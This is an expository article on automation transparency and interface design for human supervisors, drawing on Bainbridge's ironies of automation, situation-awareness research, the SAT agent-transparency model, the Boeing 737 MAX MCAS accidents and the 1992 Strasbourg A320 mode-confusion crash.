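# Automation transparency and interface design that support human intervention

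## What a human supervisor needs in order to take over from automation

Automation transparency is a design goal for machines that work under human supervision. A transparent system is usually one that shows its supervisor its goals, reasoning, current activity and limits, though some designers use the word for a tool so unobtrusive that its user stops noticing it. Pilots, power-station crews and, more recently, scientists who delegate work to AI agents have to notice when the machine goes wrong and then take over. Transparency is meant to help them do both.

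*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A computer reads the sensors, works out a correction and drives the machinery, while a person sets the goal and steps in occasionally. With a thermostat, one of the simplest examples, someone picks a temperature and the device switches the boiler on and off to hold it. In *Automation*, Sheridan splits the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. The difficulties arise in the middle steps, such as monitoring and diagnosis.

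### Bainbridge's ironies

In the classic account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a process can enlarge the problems of its human operator. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in her sense as a solution that increases the problem.

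"Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable and wants to remove him from the system. The designer automates whatever he can specify and leaves the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The two most important are checking that the automatic system works and taking over when it does not.

A supervisor needs manual skill to take over, and that skill decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again and have trouble telling whether a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction caused an odd reading. The operator also takes over when skill is most needed, because by then something has usually gone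 wrong and the process needs unusual handling.

The supervisor also needs two kinds of knowledge. The first is general knowledge of how the plant behaves. People acquire it by using it and seeing the results, and they have trouble recalling it if they rarely use it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills. The second is an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to develop this. Someone who must take over in a hurry hasn't had that time, and so acts on very little information.

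Bainbridge argued that the human monitor of an automated system "has been given an impossible task." Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The operator also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster and weigh more variables than a person can. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and it is unclear what that judgement is worth if human judgement was inadequate for the task to begin with.

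### What she recommended for displays

Much of the later work on displays takes up suggestions that Bainbridge made in passing. When operators must notice a rare event quickly, she wanted them to have artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She also wanted some analysis of the alarms, because a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She proposed showing target values beside actual ones so that deviations stand out. But she noted that an operator who expects no failure will not look at the screen, and that a computer that can generate the target values could also compare them with the actual ones.

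Her most pointed advice concerns hidden failures. An automatic controller counteracts any disturbance, so the variable everyone is watching stays near its target while the underlying fault grows, and the trend shows only when it is past controlling. She called this camouflage. She recommended that the automation also monitor unusual movements of variables, and her general rule was that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Many engineers would instinctively make a system degrade gracefully instead.

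Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even when a faster or better method exists. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with the result cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement. The operator must also know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. She wanted some source of each basic type of information to stay permanently in view, and wrote that "Operators should not have to page between displays" to learn about trouble in a part of the plant they are not thinking about. She warned against screens that show only what a given phase of operation requires, because a display that is ideal for normal operation can hide the start of something abnormal.

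Bainbridge had no doubt that easily understood displays support fast reactions, but she was unsure whether they also build the knowledge an operator needs in an emergency. People remember material better the more they have had to think about its meaning. Bainbridge therefore speculated that an operator who can take in a well-designed display without thinking may learn less about the plant and be less able to cope when something unfamiliar happens.

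### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop state

Operators came in early to get a running sense of the process, which is close to what researchers now call situation awareness. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, an air traffic controller perceives the altitudes and headings of two aircraft, understands that they are converging at the same altitude, and projects that they will pass too close in a few minutes.

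*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. A display that raises awareness scores therefore makes a better intervention more likely, but evaluators still have to measure the intervention itself.

A supervisor who has lost this awareness, and is slow or unable to take over as a result, is out of the loop. Endsley, in lecture slides on automation, describes the problem as keeping track of the state of the automation and the state of the system it controls at the same time. The distinction matters for design because a screen can show one of these very well and show almost nothing about the other. For example, a pilot may know exactly which setting the autopilot is in and not know that ice is building up on the wings.

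In a 1995 experiment, Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, and then made the program fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people think less about a result they only receive than about one they work out. If they are right, this is a problem for transparency, because showing more information to a passive reader does not by itself make the reader active.

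### How much more automation costs

A system's degree of automation depends on how much it does at each of four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. It found that people tend to perform worse when automation fails if the degree of automation is higher. They call this the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

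The meta-analysis ranked the designs within each experiment from less to more automated and correlated that ranking with each outcome using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to +1. Routine performance clearly improved with more automation (an average of +0.51). Workload fell, but only weakly (−0.24), and it rose steeply in two of the experiments. Situation awareness also fell (−0.29). When the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had been using more automation did worse (−0.34).

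Performance after a breakdown fell most steeply when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Across the six experiments that compared automation on both sides of that boundary, the correlation between degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is a strong correlation based on little data, as at least two of the six never measured such performance. The analysts found no sign that the type of display reduced the trade-off, but sensibly concluded little from so few experiments.

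A newer laboratory study supports this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 students manage a simulated air sector. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the decision to the student. For the other half, it resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, and students with the more automated version were slower to resolve them.

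These are students, though, and so were most of the people in the 18 experiments. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four showed little of the predicted pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the trade-off holds for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but doubted that designers could learn anything from it about a nuclear control room.

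In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures, automated to different degrees, in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Situation awareness increased with more automation, but the expected effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The automation, which guided operators through written procedures, never failed. A valve in the plant failed instead, and working automation might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. To measure awareness, the experimenters asked operators which readings were important, a question that someone who knows the plant can answer without knowing whether the valve is open or shut. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition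 it could have missed a real effect. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a slide presentation on the same experiment, also reports some evidence that fits the lumberjack pattern, since operators rated their out-of-the-loop difficulty higher the more automated the procedure was.

The reply seems right on the narrow point that an experiment in which the automation never fails cannot show what happens when it does. But a supervisor in a real plant has to cope with the stuck valve too. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly in some cases and too broadly in others, using three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow definition. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the trade-off holds in complex workplaces. The laboratory result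 is reasonably firm for novices, but there is little evidence either way for professionals.

### The intervention chain

Better displays are the usual proposal for reducing the problems that follow automation failure, whatever their size. According to slides hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater problems when it fails, and transparency can mitigate them by supporting situation awareness. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) goes further and gives human factors specialists the primary job of specifying how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, including when the automation performs as designed but an unsafe event still follows.

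The argument that a display will help a supervisor intervene has five premises, which form an intervention chain: the display shows the relevant fact, the supervisor looks at it, she understands what it means, she recognises that something is wrong, and she can still act in time.

In the thermostat example, someone has left a window open, and the thermostat correctly keeps the room at 20 degrees by running the boiler continuously to replace the lost heat. This is an example of Bainbridge's camouflage because the automation hides the problem by compensating for it. A display of room temperature alone breaks the chain at the first link, since it gives the owner no sign of the heat loss. Adding a figure for boiler output helps only if she sees it, knows what "95%" refers to, and suspects an open window rather than blaming the frost outside. Even then, she may be reading the figure on her phone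 at work, an hour from home, and unable to close the window.

If any link fails, the display contributes nothing to the remedy, though the owner might still feel the draught and shut the window. A strong link cannot make up for a weak one. Suppose each link holds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones held. The whole chain then holds with probability 0.9^5, or about 0.59. A redesign that makes the figure clear to everyone who reads it raises the third link's probability to 1 and the total to about 0.66. If the owner looks at the display only one time in ten, the total cannot exceed 0.1, however good the display is.

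Whether a supervisor can act in time depends less on the display than on how fast the failure develops, and Bainbridge sorted the cases by speed. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Where the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator. Some failures, such as some in a pressurised-water reactor, unfold within seconds and without warning, so they need a reliable automatic response because no display can help an operator deal with them. Bainbridge advised against building the plant if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

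## What "transparency" means, and when automation should stay invisible

Someone has to decide what a supervisor should see before a display can show it. Asking for "transparent" automation does not settle this, because the word has two established meanings that call for opposite designs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls them seeing-into and seeing-through transparency.

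Automation has seeing-into transparency if its operator can observe its responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Researchers who study how people work with machines usually mean this by "transparency." Automation has seeing-through transparency if the user seems to act directly on the task and does not notice the technology in between.

The second meaning is common in teleoperation, where a person moves a control handle and a distant robot arm copies the movement. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) describes an ideal system in which the robot follows the operator's movements exactly and the operator gets a realistic sense of the remote place without feeling the equipment. Communication delay spoils this effect. An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the body, is transparent in the same way if it follows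 the wearer's limbs without resisting them.

Suppose software in a surgical robot filters the tremor out of the surgeon's hand movements. A designer who wants seeing-into transparency would show when the filter is acting, how much movement it is removing and when it might mistake a small deliberate movement for a tremor. A designer who wants seeing-through transparency would leave all of that off the screen and tune the filter until the surgeon forgets about it. The first designer's indicators would draw attention to the filter, which the second designer is trying to avoid. A specification that only requires "more transparency" could lead to either design. Skraaning and colleagues would like to rename the seeing-into kind "apparency", a word that Sheridan and Verplank introduced in 1978, though most of their report still uses "seeing-into transparency".

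### Ideas that overlap with seeing-into transparency

Explainability is narrower than transparency. An explainable system gives reasons for its outputs, but an operator could get a good explanation of every decision and still not know what the system will do next. AI developers often have to construct these explanations afterwards because the model is too complex for anyone to follow directly. They might build a simpler model that imitates it, or rank the inputs by how much each influenced the result. Developers originally made these tools for each other, and only later for the people who use the systems.

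Interpretability by design is a property of a system's workings, whether or not the interface displays them. A thermostat follows a simple rule, but an owner who cannot see the set temperature still does not know what the device is meant to do. Some AI researchers use "transparent" only for models that are interpretable by design, which they call glass boxes, and call the rest black boxes. An unexplained black box keeps its workings out of view, as seeing-through transparency does, but because they are complicated, not because anyone chose to hide them. Its engineers may understand them no better than its users do.

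A system that reports its confidence, for example "80% sure", gives its operator a useful figure, but the figure doesn't show the system's goal or the reasons for it. It is also only as reliable as the system's information, so a system with a broken sensor can report high confidence in a wrong answer.

Disclosure to regulators serves people other than the operator, often at another time. A working group of the IEEE, an engineering standards body, began drafting a transparency standard with separate levels for users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the general public. Alonso and de la Puente describe Winfield and Jirotka's proposal that robots carry an "ethical black box" modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. Such a recorder could help investigators establish why a robot hurt someone, but it would not help the operator intervene to prevent the injury.

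### The SAT model

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is the most ambitious attempt to specify what an operator should see. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) developed it for the US Army Research Laboratory, with a focus on soldiers who work alongside robots and planning software. The researchers call such a system an agent because it pursues goals with some independence.

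The model has three levels, adapted from the three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts, their chances of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

Suppose an agent manages several drones at a military base. It recommends sending drone B to inspect a hole in the fence at night, although drone A is closer. A level 1 display would show the goal (inspect the hole), the proposal (send B), and B's fuel and speed. It would also show B's route on a map as a dashed line that turns solid when the operator approves it.

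At level 2, the display would give the reason, which is that A has no night camera. Chen and colleagues cite a way to show this at a glance, in which an icon's size shows how soon a vehicle can arrive and its opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the task. A would appear large and faint, and B smaller and solid. A row of blocks could show the fuel in B's tank, with a red line at the point where it must refuel, so that the operator could see how close the trip would bring B to that point.

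At level 3, the display would predict that B will arrive in five to eight minutes. It would draw wide margins around the stretch of the route where wind makes B's path uncertain, and show that the prediction relies on a two-hour-old weather report. Chen and colleagues recommend considering ranges instead of numerical probabilities, which people find confusing.

Each level gives the operator a different way to catch a mistake. Someone who sees that the agent has picked the wrong hole can object at level 1. Someone who knows that a technician fitted A with a night camera this morning can object at level 2, and someone who sees fog through the window can object at level 3. In each case the operator supplies a fact that the agent lacks. An operator who knows only what the agent knows would have little to check the plan against, even with a complete display.

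The levels are separate kinds of information that do not have to build on one another, so the proposal and the expected outcome may be enough when time is short. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency. A display that shows that an agent is unreliable should make people trust that agent less, and the display succeeds if people accept the agent's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. In the intervention chain, the SAT model is a proposal about what to show and how to help people understand it, but it cannot ensure that the operator looks at the display or has enough time to act.

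Lyons (2013) had published a broader list a year earlier in *Being Transparent about Transparency*. The "robot-to-human" part covers the robot's purpose, its current task, its method of analysis and its understanding of its surroundings. The "robot-of-human" part, which has no counterpart in the original SAT model, covers what the robot understands about the division of labour and the person's condition, such as fatigue. Lyons expected training to convey some of this information along with the interface. He wrote that if a robot might override its operator, the operator should know beforehand when and why this could happen.

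### Criticism of the SAT model

The SAT model is hard to apply consistently in design. Skraaning and colleagues found that designs labeled with the same SAT level displayed different information, even when they came from the laboratory that had developed the model. Some designs also displayed information from one level at another, or repeated it at several levels.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes a display for a robotic mule. Its level 1 version already shows the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, and its level 2 version adds the top "motivator" behind the robot's actions. By the 2014 definitions, both belong at level 2. Studies also differ in how they treat uncertainty. The model and one experiment with a planning agent put it at level 3, but a replication of that experiment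 made it a separate condition.

An experiment on "level 2" tests one particular screen. If people do no better with that screen, the model may be wrong or the designer may have put the wrong things on the screen, and the result does not show which. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested three versions of an early mule display and found no significant differences in situation awareness. The paper acknowledges that getting from the theory to an actual design was not easy.

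Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence and found it mixed. Task performance and trust sometimes improved as designers added levels of transparency, but workload mostly did not change as predicted, and the few results on situation awareness were weak. The reviewers also wanted the experiments to include a baseline condition. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, Bhaskara (2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's defence science agency. Showing an agent's reasoning generally helped performance, but adding more information sometimes made performance worse.

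The model's developers read this research more favourably. In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) wrote that operators' performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent. "Consistently" is too strong, because in one experiment in the 2018 paper by much the same team, the most detailed explanations left operators about as complacent as no explanation.

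The developers make a more defensible claim when they present SAT as a way to identify the information that people and agents need for joint decisions. Identifying that information does not determine how to lay it out, and different tasks may well need different content at the same level. In their 2018 revision of the model, information flows in both directions, so an operator who sees that the agent is working around an unimportant constraint can tell it to ignore that constraint and plan again.

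SAT is therefore a useful checklist, and a designer who leaves out an agent's uncertainty should at least have a reason. But there isn't enough evidence to predict that each added level will help people supervise better.

### Two hidden systems

Many successful machines display little of what they do. Electronic stability control detects that a car is not going where the driver is steering, and brakes individual wheels to bring it back into line. It acts without the driver's approval, and the driver may notice only a lamp flashing on the dashboard. A driver in a skid has no time to read an explanation. Skraaning and colleagues credit stability control with saving thousands of lives a year worldwide, and see little technical reason to design it for seeing-into transparency.

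The Boeing 737 MAX airliner also had a hidden system. Its larger engines did not fit under the wings of the old design, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up. This made it more likely that pilots would raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack, was too high during manual flight, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aim was seeing-through transparency, since a pilot would seem to be flying an older 737.

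Boeing left MCAS out of the flight crew's operations manual and out of the training for pilots moving to the MAX, with the approval of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It considered a separate light to warn pilots of an MCAS failure but dropped the idea. Commercial motives played a part. The minutes of one meeting record a concern that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

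Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board and bringing the total to 346 deaths. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In both accidents a faulty sensor reported too high an angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose towards the ground.

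The KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, investigated the first crash and found that MCAS was vulnerable to a wrong reading because it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, as quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the investigators also found that Boeing had assumed crews would deal with a malfunction within three seconds, although the crews did not know the system existed. In its simulator tests, Boeing had never considered MCAS activating repeatedly, as it did on the Lion Air flight. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* notes that the three-second figure followed FAA guidance.

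The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) quotes a KNKT statement that the lack of guidance in manuals and training made it harder for crews to respond properly. Boeing had also not correctly developed an indicator that should have revealed the sensor error, so the flight crew could not record the error, and maintenance staff did not learn from them which sensor to look for.

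### When automation can stay hidden

Stability control has better inputs than MCAS had. A stability controller combines several measurements, such as the steering angle, the speed of each wheel and the rotation of the car, so it has some chance of detecting an implausible one, whereas MCAS acted on one sensor. Skraaning and colleagues speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree and the sensors had been less prone to maintenance errors.

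They also differ in authority, meaning how strongly the automation can act against the operator. Stability control briefly brakes a wheel to help turn the car in the direction the driver is already steering. MCAS moved a control surface powerful enough to put the aircraft into a dive, and kept moving it while the pilots fought to raise the nose.

For transparency, the most important difference is who has to deal with a failure. If stability control stops working, the driver carries on driving an ordinary car. When MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots had to recognise the problem and trim the aircraft by hand. Boeing had made them part of the safety system but withheld what they needed for the job. Automation can stay hidden if nobody has to intervene when it fails. If the safety case relies on the crew to respond, the crew needs to be able to tell when the automation is acting and know how to stop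 it.

*The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* (Jamieson, Skraaning and Joe, 2022) calls the accidents a catastrophic failure of automation transparency. That is fair, but more transparency might not have been enough to prevent them. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the Lion Air crash, so pilots had at least some information before the second crash. A failure light might not have helped much either, because software that reads a single sensor can't easily detect that the sensor is wrong.

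The repairs changed MCAS's sensor inputs and its authority. The first two safety issues in the FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) are MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and a reset that let it repeat its commands. Boeing called its redesign of how the sensors work with MCAS the most significant change. This fits Bainbridge's advice that failures too fast for a person to handle need a reliable automatic response.

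Hiding automation can cause problems even when the automation works. Stability control can camouflage a slippery road, in the way Bainbridge described, by correcting each small slide before the driver feels it. The flashing lamp is a simple but partial remedy. Showing too much is also a risk. Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into design for advanced automation would almost certainly overload operators, and they cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which such information distracted people from their main tasks.

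Stability control and MCAS are famous because one works and the other failed, so comparing them cannot establish a general rule. Skraaning and colleagues found no existing guidance on when to use each kind of transparency. Designers can at least determine, before an accident, whether a person is the fallback if the automation fails.

### How much an operator needs to understand

Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three levels of comprehension that designers might aim for. With full comprehension, operators deeply understand how the automation works inside (a glass box). With attainable comprehension, they get what they need to form a simplified rationale for the decisions of otherwise opaque automation (a translucent box). With minimal comprehension, the automation is invisible to them (a black box), as in seeing-through transparency.

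Full comprehension is realistic for automation that follows fixed rules, such as a computerised operating procedure. More capable systems tend to be harder to understand, so an industry that insisted on full comprehension might have to do without them. Skraaning and colleagues think attainable comprehension may be the form to develop for such systems, but in 2020 they found no explicit design framework for it.

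Their definition also has the wrong goal. The simplified rationale is supposed to help operators justify the automation's decisions and trust them, but a plausible rationale can do that for a wrong decision as easily as for a right one. Chen and colleagues' standard for SAT displays is better because it also includes whether people reject bad recommendations.

The 737 MAX suggests what a useful simplified account would contain. Its pilots needed to know that a system called MCAS could move the stabiliser without them, that it depended on a single sensor, and how to stop it. They did not need to know the software line by line. This information would have fitted on a page of the manual, but even then, pilots in the air would have needed a way to recognise within seconds that MCAS was moving the stabiliser.

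## Displays of what the automation is doing and will do next

Three kinds of display can help a supervisor follow automation such as MCAS. A state display shows which parts of the automation are engaged and how close they are to the limit of their authority. A mode display shows the setting that determines how the automation interprets a command. An intent display shows the automation's current target and its next action.

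Displays can show an automated system's state, its mode, or its intent. For example, a pilot whose autopilot is holding the aircraft level might turn a knob to 090, which means east. In one mode, the autopilot points the nose east and lets the wind push the aircraft sideways. In another, it corrects for the wind so that the aircraft travels east over the ground. A light that shows the autopilot is on is a state display, and it looks the same in both modes. A mode display shows which mode the autopilot is using. An intent display might show that the aircraft will roll out of its turn at 090 and start descending to 3,000 feet in four miles. The list of planned steps that some AI agents produce before acting is also an intent display. An altimeter doesn't belong to any of these types because it shows the aircraft's altitude, not what the automation is doing.

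### Mode confusion

A mode error occurs when someone gives a command that suits one mode while the machine is in another. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe how this problem grew as cockpits became more automated. An airliner's flight management system can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing. Unlike a word processor, which changes mode only when its user tells it to, the system also changes mode by itself when it reaches a target altitude or has to prevent an unsafe speed. A pilot can therefore lose track of the mode without touching anything. Sarter and Woods use the term "mode awareness" for the ability to follow and anticipate these changes.

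One example is the Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the automation also switched to open descent mode because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. In this mode, the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

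Sarter and Woods then tested how well pilots kept track of modes with the displays they already had. Twenty airline pilots each flew a 60-minute scenario in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours of experience in highly automated cockpits, and the other six were finishing their training for one. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer introduced failures. The researchers used these failures and their own questions to find out what each pilot believed about the automation.

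Most pilots managed the routine tasks, such as changing the route. But when the researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 described a procedure that left the autothrottle connected. Below 64 knots, a connected autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards take-off power, so it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. Only five pilots could name both of the main mode labels that appear during the take-off run, and only five knew the height at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available.

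Some pilots also entered a new target but did not engage a mode that would take the aircraft to it. Five of the six pilots in training did this, nine times in all, and two of the 14 experienced pilots did it once each. These pilots could see the new target on a screen while the aircraft continued as before. One participant said afterwards that they had been unaware of this gap in their knowledge.

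The study compared pilots, not displays, so it cannot show how much a better display would have helped. The questions may also have made the pilots think harder about the automation than they would on an ordinary flight. Still, unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain the results, since most of the participants had hundreds of hours in such cockpits.

*Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter's review of twenty years of research, lists poor feedback and inadequate mental models of the automation among the main causes of mode errors. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* distinguishes mistakes about which mode is active, how that mode behaves, and what will happen next. A label can correct the first kind of mistake, but it does little for a pilot who reads it correctly and does not know how the mode behaves. To predict the next change, a pilot needs an intent display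 or a good memory.

The problem has persisted for years. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted the Air Transport Association, which represented US airlines, calling for near-term action against "commonly occurring" mode errors. Barshi, citing work from 2024, writes that aviation still struggles with automation that behaves in ways its supervisors did not expect.

### The descent into Strasbourg

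On the evening of 20 January 1992, an A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs what the autopilot was doing and what the crew could see of it.

The captain had correctly calculated that the approach needed a 3.3-degree descent path. To fly it on autopilot, he had to press a button in the middle of the control panel to select flight-path-angle mode, then set the angle with a knob some distance to the right. In vertical-speed mode, the same knob and window set and displayed the vertical speed, with the last two zeros left off. A path of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "33". The numerals were three times as large as the letters that identified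 the mode.

On the leading account, the captain set 3.3 while the autopilot was still in vertical-speed mode. The rate of descent on a sloping path is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101.3 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.0577. At 145 knots, a plausible speed for the last part of an approach, the intended path gives:

145 × 101.3 × 0.0577 ≈ 850 feet per minute

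The aircraft's ground speed was about 170 knots when it began to descend, which gives a calculated descent rate of about 990 feet per minute. The Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993) gives the normal rate as approximately 800 feet per minute. The autopilot descended at 3,300 feet per minute, which at 170 knots is a path of about 11 degrees.

The table compares what each kind of display would have shown for the two descents. The heights assume the aircraft starts at 5,000 feet and ignore the seconds it needs to settle into its descent. The aircraft crashed into a mountainside at about 2,620 feet.

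| Information | 3.3-degree path | 3,300 feet per minute | What the crew had |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is engaged | Autopilot, descending | Autopilot, descending | A display that looked the same either way |
| Mode | Flight path angle | Vertical speed | Small labels on the control panel and the main flight display |
| Target | 3.3 degrees | 3,300 feet per minute | "3.3" or "33", on the control panel only |
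| Height after one minute | About 4,000 feet | About 1,700 feet | No prediction |
| Closeness to the limit | Well within it | Well within it | No help, since the panel accepts up to 6,000 feet per minute |

An explicit target would also have given the earliest warning. The descent began 58 seconds before impact. For the first 26 seconds the aircraft was not yet below the correct path, so a pilot who compared its height with the chart would have found no error. A displayed target of "3,300 feet per minute" would have been visibly wrong from the first second. At the next height check on the chart, the aircraft was about 550 feet below the minimum and 18 seconds from the mountain. The investigators calculated that the autopilot would have needed seven seconds to stop the descent, which left the crew about 11 seconds to notice the problem and decide what to do.

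The Commission of Investigation could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. It thought a mix-up of the modes was quite probable, but the captain may instead have meant to use vertical speed and dialled in the 3.3 from his briefing out of habit. The mode label would then have matched his intention, and only a display of the target or the predicted path could have exposed the error. The commission also considered a fault in the control panel, which it thought very improbable. Such a fault could have corrupted the number sent to the autopilot while the panel still showed the right one. A target display would reveal this only if it showed the value the autopilot received rather than the value the pilot entered.

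By 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, the French aviation authority had warned airlines about confusing the two modes, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Concerning the Crew* (1993). The Commission of Investigation (1993) recommended that the A320 show the target on the main flight display, where the crew could already check their heading, altitude and speed targets. It also recommended that the control panel show the target in unambiguous units. A later version of the panel shows vertical speed as a four-digit number.

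During certification testing, four crews made 50 flights and 20 simulator flights. Observers recorded 97 errors, but none of these led the assessors to question how the cockpit presented its modes. Yet the Commission of Investigation found that pilots made many errors of this type during A320 training. The investigators wrote that they could not demonstrate a direct causal link between the layout and the accident.

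### Labels that nobody reads

The Strasbourg pilots had a correct mode label in front of them, so another label might not have saved them. When the mode changes, the A320 draws a white box around the new label for ten seconds. The Commission of Investigation estimated that a pilot can read the label only when looking within about two degrees of it. A pilot looking at the middle of the main flight display may still notice the box appear, but one working on a navigation problem on the neighbouring screen can miss it.

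Both pilots had such a problem, because the controller's directions had not lined them up with the runway. The vertical-speed indicator turned amber about 40 seconds before impact and stayed amber. Twelve seconds later the captain extended the airbrakes, evidently because he had seen on the main flight display that the aircraft was speeding up, but he did not react to the amber figure on the same display. Air Inter required its pilots to call out mode changes, but neither pilot did so when the descent began.

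The investigators inferred all this from voices and control movements because they had no eye-tracking data. Eye-tracking might not have settled the matter, because people can look at a display and miss what it shows. In the 20-pilot experiment, the observer cut off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indication and the guidance bars then disappeared from the attitude display. Sarter and Woods did not time the responses, but they report that some pilots took several minutes to realise what had happened while looking directly at that display.

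Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to signal a fault. A similar problem could have arisen at Strasbourg, where a button that showed altitude in metres sat next to the knob for setting the descent and looked nearly identical to the button for changing modes. If the captain pressed it by mistake, he would have had to notice that the mode change he expected had not appeared.

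Pilots have a lot to look at during an approach, so Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch. On some aircraft the thrust levers move as the automation changes engine power, so a pilot can feel the change, but the A320's levers stay still. The Commission of Investigation calculated that moving levers would have ended up about a fifth of their range away from the position for a correct descent. It judged that this movement would have helped very little, because it would have been in the direction the crew expected.

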